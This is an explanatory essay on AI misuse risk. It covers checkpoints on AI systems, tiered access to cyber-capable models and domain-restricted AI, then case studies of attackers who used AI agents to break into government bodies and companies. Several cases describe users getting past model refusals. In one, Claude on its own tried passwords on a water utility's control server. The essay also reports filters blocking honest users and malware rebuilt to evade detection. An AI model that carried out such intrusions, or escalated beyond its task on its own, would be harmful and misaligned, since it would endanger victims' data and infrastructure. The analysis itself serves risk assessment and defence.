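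*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another critique of the 2025 essay, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. An AI system could create this risk just by making pathogens technically easier to design and produce, even if it didn't act on its own or have its own aims. The critique claims that leading models already give people meaningful uplift, which is the ability to do more with a model than without it. It adds that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about institutions, not about AI or what a motivated attacker could do with it.

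Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded the point about attackers. The critique goes too far in saying they ignore biological attacks, because the 2025 essay calls the risk of bioweapons real and recommends acting where attackers buy their materials. The critique also accepts that their policies on resilience may survive its objections. The disagreement is about how far the remaining obstacles can prevent attacks. For instance, if an AI system could supply most of the missing skill, the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would have to stop people whom a lack of skill used to stop.

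Many software attacks and frauds require no materials or laboratory. They may still require skill, and a fraudster needs some way to get the money out, but preventing harm depends more heavily on defences. Most of these defences, such as mail filters, operate only after the attack has begun, so they are not checkpoints, though they can still prevent harm.

### Defenders who have to budget and buy

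The AI Futures Project's main reply on adoption is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is a hospital buying a sepsis tool. After long hours of meetings, the medical director makes an official decision, and the hospital then pays the supplier millions of dollars, hires specialists to connect the tool to its systems and sends its doctors on training courses. By contrast, a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just opens it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through any institution.

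They give this example to show how fast AI can spread, and don't apply it to security. But the same difference exists between an attacker and the organisation he attacks, because approval friction slows only the organisation. The attacker can adopt a new model on the day it comes out, as the doctor does. A hospital that wants an AI system to search its network for weaknesses has to find the money, get the purchase approved, check the supplier and connect the new tool to machines that patients depend on.

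Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge much of the problem. They say AI might upset the balance in cybersecurity again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and at real risk. They consider existing help for defenders, such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for organisations that can't do it themselves, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

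Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available AI models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If the developer of a powerful new model gives it to defenders first, they have roughly that long to prepare before similar models are openly available. A large software company can do a lot in that time, but a school district that sets its budget once a year may not have approved the purchase of new defences by then.

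The table roughly shows the effect of such a delay. If a new model takes the attacker from one unit of effort to five, the expected number of zero days rises from 0.9 to 4.5, then falls to 2.5 once the defender has the same model. This is only an analogy, because the software's maker usually looks for unknown flaws, and a hospital's own weak points include old passwords and fixes that haven't been installed, which are easier to exploit than a zero day.

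Part of this delay disappears when the defence is built into the product. A school that uses a common browser gets the maker's fixes automatically and doesn't have to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor put browsers, operating systems and mail filters among the best protections against phishing, and large companies supply all three. The school benefits much less if it runs specialised software, or equipment whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

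Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about technology and defence, thinks this second group is large. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) expects that the protection Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model brings to leading organisations will not reach everyone else, whose systems will stay unpatched for years. He also argues that buying better security once won't be enough, because attackers' tools keep improving and defenders have to raise their spending at the same rate. He hopes the next generation of AI defences will restore a stable balance. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes OpenAI's Daybreak proposal for defensive AI but also warns that it doesn't cover everyone who needs defending.

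More spending on security would help, but the organisations concerned have reasons to delay it. According to an article from the Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, energy, water, transport, healthcare and finance are the sectors most exposed to sabotage by computer, and also have the strongest short-term incentives to stay connected. Managers defer investment in resilience because its value is almost impossible to measure until something goes wrong, whereas digital connections save money at once. Dropping all the checks on what a hospital buys would be unwise, since the sepsis tool worked in its maker's tests and failed on the ward.

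Governments could pay for defences that individual organisations neglect, but their record is weak. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the longstanding complaint that governments are "massively underinvesting" in protection against large risks such as pandemics. In the sequel they call the American government's resilience efforts underwhelming. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to pass warnings quickly to thousands of schools and utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan say the federal government struggles to do this because veto points and procedures have accumulated over decades. A programme to protect small hospitals may therefore need more approvals than the attack it is meant to stop.

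## The argument for placing the check on the AI system

Someone who can carry out a dangerous plan with only a laptop doesn't need anyone's approval, and the victims' defences may or may not stop the attack. If that person asks an AI system for the plan, and no official, lender or supplier will ever examine it, the company that runs the system is the last party that can refuse to provide it.

This checkpoint does well on two of the four questions in the checkpoint test. It has no threshold, since the company can screen one short request from a private person as easily as a bank's. The company also sees the wording of the request, which can reveal the user's purpose, as when someone asks for a way to cheat pensioners. A shop that sells a window pane learns nothing about the buyer's plans. Other requests reveal less. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that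 a security team needs the same capabilities to find and fix a flaw as an attacker needs to exploit it, so the same request could come from either. It is harder to say whether the check is mandatory, and the American government gave more than one answer in 2026.

### Thompson's case for restriction

Derek Thompson, the journalist who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not of safety, thinks some models may be too dangerous to sell. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) begins by calling their essay one of the wisest about AI and conceding that new technologies normally go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. He also accepts that arms races between attack and defence are normal and usually settle into a new balance.

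Thompson then asks what follows if AI is different from earlier technologies. Many technologists expect AI systems to build better AI systems, which will build better ones in turn, and Thompson cites Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, who gives this a 60% chance of starting by 2028. Thompson remarks that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Kapoor and Narayanan's sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out the rest of his reasoning, which is that AI's dangers emerge without even the developers foreseeing them, so the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide and the government has to make "extraordinary regulations" that keep some products off the market.

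Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, had already impressed Thompson in April. In *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's safety and monitoring methods didn't seem sufficient to prevent a catastrophe if hundreds of millions of people got the model at once. Mythos fits his point about emergence fairly well, because it is a general-purpose model and not a specialised hacking tool.

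If dangers are hard to foresee, that is a reason to put the check on the AI system, because each check at a later stage covers only one kind of danger. A company that screens DNA orders, for example, can't stop fraud. But some checks on the AI system also depend on foresight. A filter for dangerous topics stops only those the developer thought to list. To guard against a danger nobody has thought of, the developer would have to hold back the whole model for testing or release it to a few users first. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, seems to favour such a staggered release for models like Mythos, according to Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*. As Kapoor and Narayanan complain, Thompson doesn't specify the restrictions he wants.

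### How a company can refuse

The simplest method is to refuse particular requests. Anthropic sells a public version of Mythos under the name Fable, with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by risk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers block high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing working attacks, and most biology research. A less capable model then answers the user. Such filters also block honest users. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version and says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

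A company can also monitor accounts and ban those that misuse its models. By default, Anthropic keeps what Mythos users type and receive for 30 days. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, but often only after the user has his answer, in which case it can stop only his later requests. It also drives away customers. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, business clients disliked the rule, and Anthropic came to list it as a business risk, particularly if rivals stopped keeping such data. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop. Anthropic now lets some clients store the records on their own servers. Automated checks still look for signs of an attack and alert both Anthropic and the client, but Anthropic can't read the data behind the alert.

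The third method is a know-your-customer check, which means verifying who a client is before serving them. Banks are legally required to do this, while AI companies mostly do it by choice. AI companies use the result to decide how much of a model's ability each client can use, which is known as tiered access.

Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of the first two tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model. The test consists of ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, and Anthropic ran each one five times.

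| Access | Who can get it | Result of the 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | The filters blocked all 50 at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams protecting their own systems, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | The filters blocked 46 at some point; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations with permission to attack a system in order to test it | The filters blocked none; 34 succeeded |

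The model is the same in every row, and only the customer's status changes. The 34 successes are a 68% success rate, almost the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives for Opus 5.5 without any safeguards. Nearly all the protection on tasks like these at the Red Team tier therefore comes from vetting the customer, though real-time blocks remain for acts that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption. The zero in the first row may overstate the protection, because a criminal could word his requests more carefully than a benchmark does.

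The third tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks. It is for a small group of organisations authorised to test power grids, flight systems or the networks that banks use to pay each other. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the American government vet each organisation together.

### Mythos and Astra in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access because the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and because the company expected such capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would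 need safeguards that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier.

Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order applied even to the company's own non-American staff, and Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling both models for everyone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that no rules described how or on what evidence the government could do this, and that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier. By 27 June the government had allowed more than 100 American organisations to use Mythos 5 again,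 according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

Access to Mythos was still restricted at the end of November. Anthropic had released version 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November, and it opened access to approved security teams in American public bodies on 30 November, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Some business customers outside the vetting programme can use the model indirectly, through a defensive product that scans their code for flaws, but they cannot ask it arbitrary questions.

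OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra. It warned about the model's hacking ability but still released it in September, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The Free Press Journal noted that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Customers who want fuller functions have to join OpenAI's Daybreak programme. OpenAI split the programme into two tiers in August, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue is for defenders, and Daybreak Red is for customers who test systems by attacking them. In November, a limited number of Red customers became the first to get GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6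 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

So far these limits depend mostly on the companies themselves. After the Mythos announcement, Just Security argued that people should be relieved at Anthropic's choice but that it did not make them secure, since another company might choose differently. The companies also decide which defenders get help. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026), Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and the Indian software industry's association reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used around the world. Anthropic later admitted some Indian organisations without naming them.

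### Restriction by domain

All these measures withhold an ability that the model has. A developer could instead build a domain-restricted system, limited to certain fields of knowledge so that it never develops the dangerous ability. Most of the thinking behind this idea concerns AI systems with harmful aims of their own, and only some of it applies to harmful users.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a related proposal, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because its answers could manipulate the people who read them.

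Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a remedy for this, called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The system would learn only from problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. It would have difficulty deceiving people because it would have no detailed model of how they think.

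In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that is meant to have no goals and isn't confined to natural science. One part develops theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both give estimates of their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and block the action if that probability was too high.

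A malicious user supplies the goals, so an AI system with none of its own can still do damage through him. The important factor is then the knowledge he needs. The table gives a rough assessment for the five kinds of plan that mostly need no approval.

| Kind of plan | Knowledge it mainly needs | Effect of leaving out knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Programming, operating systems, networks | Small for finding flaws, large for tricking staff |
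| Financial schemes | Payment systems, markets, what victims will believe | Large for fraud, smaller for exploiting faulty code |
| Information operations | Language, politics, the audience's beliefs and fears | Very large |
| Small-scale biology and chemistry | Molecular biology, chemistry, laboratory practice | Small |
| Cheap hardware | Electronics, mechanics, control software | Small |

A science-only system would therefore help against propaganda and most fraud, but do little about the other three. It could still look for software flaws or design molecules. Mythos 5.2, for example, scores 85.1% on Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a given target, a task that requires no insight into how people think. Hubinger's proposal was not meant to address biological attacks, and it keeps the knowledge they depend on.

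Fable has nearly the opposite restriction. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* lists its extra safeguards, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. They don't restrict its knowledge of people. A company that imposed both restrictions would cover most of the entries in the table, but it would have few capabilities left to sell.

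Software knowledge is hard to remove from a model. A model that writes and repairs programs well has most of what it needs to find their flaws, and companies buy these models largely for programming. Biology might be easier to remove, but the model would lose its medical uses.

A science-only system, which lacks knowledge of people, would also be worse at refusing dangerous requests. To guess why someone wants a particular molecule, a system needs some knowledge of what people want and how they lie. Without it, the system would give a poisoner the same answer as a pharmacist. It would need a second system with that knowledge to screen requests, or a human to check the customers, and either can fail.

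### The single chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons, and consider it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls work, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent. Its core techniques are well known, and a technical breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could suddenly undo the controls. The damage would be greater if governments had neglected resilience in the meantime.

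Kapoor and Narayanan also think the controls would have to keep expanding. To enforce nonproliferation seriously, a government would have to license new models and restrict open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run them without supervision. They recall that the United States once imposed export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. But the comparison fits open-weight models better than it fits Mythos, which needs a great deal of computing power to run and whose parameters are not public, whereas protesters could print an encryption program on a T-shirt.

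Kapoor and Narayanan do think that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access may help in the short run.

When several companies offer AI systems, the check is also only as strict as the least strict company, because a user whom one company refuses can try another. Suppose ten companies offer systems that could write a certain plan, and each refuses 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a user who tries all ten has about a 40% chance of getting the plan. If even one open-weight model can write the plan and never refuses, the user can always get it.

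How much protection remains depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag in general capability at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The cyber figure is more useful for assessing software attacks, but neither figure is a good guide to biology, where an attacker needs particular skills that a general score may not reflect.

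If the British range also applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026, but they may not have. In Anthropic's November announcement, a president of the consulting firm Booz Allen says the firm's research still shows a clear American advantage in finding flaws. Booz Allen took part in Anthropic's programme and has an interest in saying so. Even if he is right, restricting the newest model doesn't prevent people from using models with last year's abilities, which may be enough for many attacks.

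### What a few months can buy

Supporters of restriction can reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. A flaw repaired before attackers can find it does no harm, however good their models later become.

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, and write, test and release a fix, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. AI systems have made finding flaws far faster. Booz Allen reports that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, work that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high severity.

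The later steps depend more on people. Mythos can draft a fix, but staff who know the system must confirm the flaw and approve the change, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic expects this work to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it. It has not published what share of the 129,000 flaws have been fixed, though that share matters more for safety than the total. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

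Large, well-run projects can move quickly. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. It prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. The Vanguard USA relays a report that the owners have patched everything OpenAI found. Every device that runs Linux still needs the update.

Suppose defenders get a new model *L* months before attackers have an equal one, and a fix takes *T* months to reach a particular computer. If *T* is larger than *L*, the computer is exposed for *T* − *L* months. If *L* is between four and seven, a computer that gets the fix within three months is safe from the flaw, while one that gets it after a year is exposed for five to eight months.

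The search for flaws starts again with each new AI model. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that every round of work on the Firefox browser with Claude has left fewer and subtler flaws to find, yet Mythos 5.2 found them at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts such a decline in remaining flaws when a defender is close to finding them all, but the faster discovery suggests that more remained than the previous AI model could find.

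Vetting also uses up part of the lead, and it adds to the approvals defenders already need. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its Defense tier within days, but a Red Team review may take weeks, and individual researchers can't apply for that tier. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

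The reply works best for software, where a company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers. Vaccines and new rules for laboratory suppliers usually take longer than four to seven months, so the same delay gives much less protection against a biological attack. The delay also does little against fraud and propaganda, since no patch stops people from being misled.

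## Software attacks by one person

A head start helps defenders more in software than in any other area, but a lone attacker also faces the fewest delays there. Since early 2026, investigators have recovered the working records of several people who used AI systems to break into other people's computers. The records show fairly clearly how far these people got, but it is harder to tell how much lasting harm they did.

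### The law acts afterwards

No authority reads a program before its author runs it. A company that rents out servers checks that customers can pay, and perhaps who they are, but not what they intend to run. If the attacker uses an AI system that a company operates, only that company is in a position to check the program beforehand.

Computer-crime law deals with acts that have already happened. In Japan, creating malicious software is itself a crime, so the police can act before there is a victim, but they still have to find out that the software exists. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) describes the country's first arrest for making malware with generative AI. Around the end of March 2023, a man from Kawasaki with no particular background in IT wrote ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Police arrested him almost fourteen months later, and a court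 gave him a three-year suspended sentence.

### Nine public bodies in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican public bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered this while searching for publicly visible traces of recent attacks. It found long conversations with Claude about the Mexican government's networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) names the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

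Gambit first reported 150 gigabytes of stolen data. Its later technical report, quoted in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, lists 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations and 3.6 million records of property owners. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million can't all be different living people. They probably include companies, dead taxpayers and duplicates.

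Two of the alleged victims dispute Gambit's account. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial systems, also analysed more than 350 of the recovered files for its *AI in the Breach* and confirmed a serious break-in at the water utility.

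It is unclear whether one person did all this. Claims Journal describes a single hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. On either account, the attack counts as the work of a lone actor. Gambit has not identified anyone and doesn't believe a foreign government was involved.

The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. They typed just over 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, and Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote activity to Claude. A GPT model helped them interpret the stolen files and produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers. Claude refused some requests throughout the campaign, but not enough to stop it. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of reports on stolen data. Both companies later banned the accounts.

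Dragos found no new techniques in the files. Most of the methods were already public, and the models only made the work faster. Claude wrote and improved the attack tools in hours, rather than the days or weeks Dragos would have expected.

### Fourteen companies and a CV

The attacker in another case seems to have been close to a beginner. He had installed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, on somebody else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recorded sessions, which document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

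He gave mostly short, vague instructions. Claude looked for exposed services and possible flaws, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it worked and collected the data. In all those sessions, Claude blocked him nine times and Codex once, but he usually got what he wanted in the end.

Both models were at least a generation behind the best ones, so tiered access to the newest model would not have stopped him. Vetting customers might not have helped either, because he had copied his Claude installation from a software developer whose server he had broken into. Anyone checking the account's owner would have found an ordinary developer.

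He seems to have profited little from his access. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth and ranked the companies by value, but Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports no confirmation in the logs that he made any money. He also failed to open a Bitcoin wallet he had stolen. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, education and employment profile, and later confirmed his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

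The logs cover only what he did through the agents on one server, so they wouldn't show a sale of data that he made elsewhere and didn't mention to Claude.

### Two teenagers

On 4 November 2025, a 15-year-old in Japan cancelled 46,812 accounts at Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. According to *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*, this took from 5 p.m. to 8:46 p.m., or about 207 cancellations a minute. He had found the flaw himself by studying the service's data traffic, and had been programming since about the fourth grade.

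NDTV reports that he told investigators he had also written the first version of the program. It ran too slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in another programming language. When the company blocked him, he found ways to continue. He said he had no grudge against the company and had picked it because he could log into so many of its accounts.

The company suspended the service on 6 November and fully restored it in December. It refunded fees and asked the affected customers to register again. It has found no sign that anyone published or misused their data. The police arrested the boy about eight months after the attack.

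Police in Sofia arrested a 19-year-old on 28 October 2026 over cyberattacks on state institutions, private companies and the national television and radio broadcasters. Prosecutors say he copied databases with names, addresses, national identity numbers and purchase histories, and offered them for sale. Dir.bg's *ГДБОП задържа 19-годишен за кибератаки с ИИ срещу институции, фирми и медии* reports damage to about a dozen companies and thousands of their customers. The charges carry five to seven years in prison, according to 24 Chasa's *ГДБОП задържа 19-годишен хакер, пробил в сайтовете на БНТ, БНР и институции* (2026). Investigators opened the formal case on the day of the arrest.

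The television broadcaster BNT, one of the victims, reports that he used AI to extract personal data and distribute malicious software. BNT doesn't name the AI system or explain what it did for him. No court has yet tested these allegations.

### How much the AI systems added

A list of successful attacks doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show what the same people could have done without AI. The human's contribution varied widely across the four cases.

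| Case | What the human contributed | What the AI system contributed | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Targets and about 1,000 prompts | Most commands, attack tools, analysis of the data | None |
| 14 companies | Vague instructions | Research, code, break-ins, valuation of the data | None |
| Streaming service | The flaw and the first program | Help with a faster program | None; he wasn't after money |
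| Sofia | Unclear | Data extraction, according to the authorities | Data offered for sale |

The boy in Japan could probably have cancelled many accounts without AI. A program that ran at a tenth of the speed would have cancelled fewer than 5,000 accounts in the same time, so how much the AI helped depends on how slow his first version was.

Two earlier Bulgarian cases allow a rough comparison with attacks from before AI assistants were common. In 2019, authorities accused a 20-year-old of copying data from the national tax agency. The data covered more than five million people and companies, according to Fakti.bg's *Това е хакерът, ударил НАП*. DeFakto.bg's *Прокуратурата е задържала хакер с псевдоним "Емил Кюлев* (2024) reports that prosecutors accused a 21-year-old of entering the systems of dozens of state bodies, banks and insurers between 2020 and early 2024. Neither report mentions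 AI. Both alleged breaches look at least as serious as the 2026 Sofia case, so that case is poor evidence that AI lets a young hacker do more damage. AI may still increase the number of young hackers who can do this much.

A better comparison comes from RAND, an American research institute, which gave people a series of "capture-the-flag" challenges, where the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. Participants had eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges, even among people with some background in security.

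In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

This is strong evidence that the skill barrier has fallen, but the later test used newer models that could also run commands themselves, whereas the chatbots in the earlier test advised a person who then did the work. The results don't separate the effects of these two changes. They do suggest that someone who gets only advice may gain much less than someone with an agent, which matters for any argument about advice-only systems. The AI systems in the Mexico and 14-company cases took actions themselves. RAND's researchers ran the agents,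 so the experiment didn't measure how often real beginners would succeed.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, studied prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. It found that novices had limited capabilities and success, while advanced users gained far more. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) puts more weight on another of the group's findings, that hackers of all skill levels were developing attacks with AI. These findings can both be true because developing an attack is easier than succeeding with it.

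Gambit, OALABS and Talos all relied on records that attackers had failed to protect. People who make such mistakes may also be worse than average at selling data or avoiding the police, so the known cases may understate what a careful attacker can do. The cases may also overstate how often beginners succeed, because investigators prefer to publish striking cases and rarely write about a beginner who fails to break into anything.

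### What simulated networks leave out

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later round of tests. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so these results are better evidence of what lone attackers may be able to use once similar models are openly available than of what they can use now.

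Doubling the success rate of a long attack takes only a small improvement at each step. If each step of a 32-step attack succeeds independently with probability *q*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *q*³². Raising the overall success rate from 30% to 60% then requires raising *q* from about 96.3% to about 98.4%.

The same arithmetic can help a defender. If somebody watching the network had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step, the attack would get through all 32 steps about 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate would drop to about 12%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often retry one that failed, so these figures only illustrate how much a weak but persistent defence could matter.

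Sperisen and colleagues likewise criticize their own challenges for using passive target systems, with nobody there to notice an intruder and respond. They want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. A simulated network also has no backups for anyone to restore, and the attacker has no reason to fear arrest.

Simulations can still show change over time. In experiments with Carnegie Mellon University, Anthropic found that models needed a specially built toolkit to succeed completely on any of several simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. After further tests, it concluded that such barriers were falling rapidly.

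Active defenders won't stop every attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group appears to be state-backed, but Anthropic expects more attackers of every kind to adopt automated methods.

### How quickly defenders repair flaws

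Repairs can be fast when one company controls both the software and the computers it runs on. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw that let some users run commands on the servers of GitHub, where programmers store and share code. According to tl;dr sec, GitHub fixed it within six hours of their report and confirmed from its records that nobody had exploited it. Organisations that run GitHub's software on their own servers have to install the update themselves.

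Attackers look for organisations that haven't patched known flaws. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that used AI tools to exploit a single such flaw. It scanned millions of targets and succeeded more than 900 times, a rate of less than one in a thousand, but an automated scan takes so little effort that the failures hardly matter. Defenders who had patched in time protected their own systems but didn't stop the operation.

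flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already.

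GitHub's six hours are not typical, because the company has skilled staff on hand, unlike many schools and hospitals, and it learned of the flaw from friendly researchers. Patching also can't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. Anthropic found that most intrusions by one criminal network, ShinyHunters, began with compromised credentials. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so the victim would have had to notice them within that time to prevent the takeover.

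### From access to lasting damage

Breaking into a poorly protected system has become easy. The records are less clear about whether one person can then do damage that is both large and lasting.

The attack on Monterrey's water utility came closest to a test with physical consequences. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude recognised on its own that one server might lead to the utility's control systems, and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the controls. More generally, Dragos has not seen AI give attackers new abilities against industrial systems, though AI does make such systems easier to find.

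Gambit's chief strategy officer said the attackers could just as easily have erased all the Mexican data and left the systems beyond recovery. That is possible, since someone who can copy a database can often delete it. But nobody tried, so we don't know how much the agencies could have restored from backups.

Some attackers make money. Tokyo police suspect three students aged 14 to 16 of signing up for mobile phone lines under other people's accounts and reselling them for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million, or about $50,000. They wrote their own program and also used ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025). They had also bought more than three billion stolen IDs and passwords, so they did not rely on AI alone. In another case, CloudSEK found that an operator's AI agents had harvested credentials from many victims and sent him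 income from cryptocurrency mining.

The strongest evidence of lasting harm by one person concerns privacy, because people's politics or health records cannot be made private again once strangers have seen them. Anthropic describes a French speaker who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe in the spring of 2026 and got into at least 14 of them. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. They then built a search engine that combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, and published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

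Anthropic has an interest in how people see the misuse of its product, and it chose these cases because they were unusual. It says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, though this attacker exploited a previously undocumented flaw. It also says humans still choose the targets and decide how to make money from the results, and that more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. A human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

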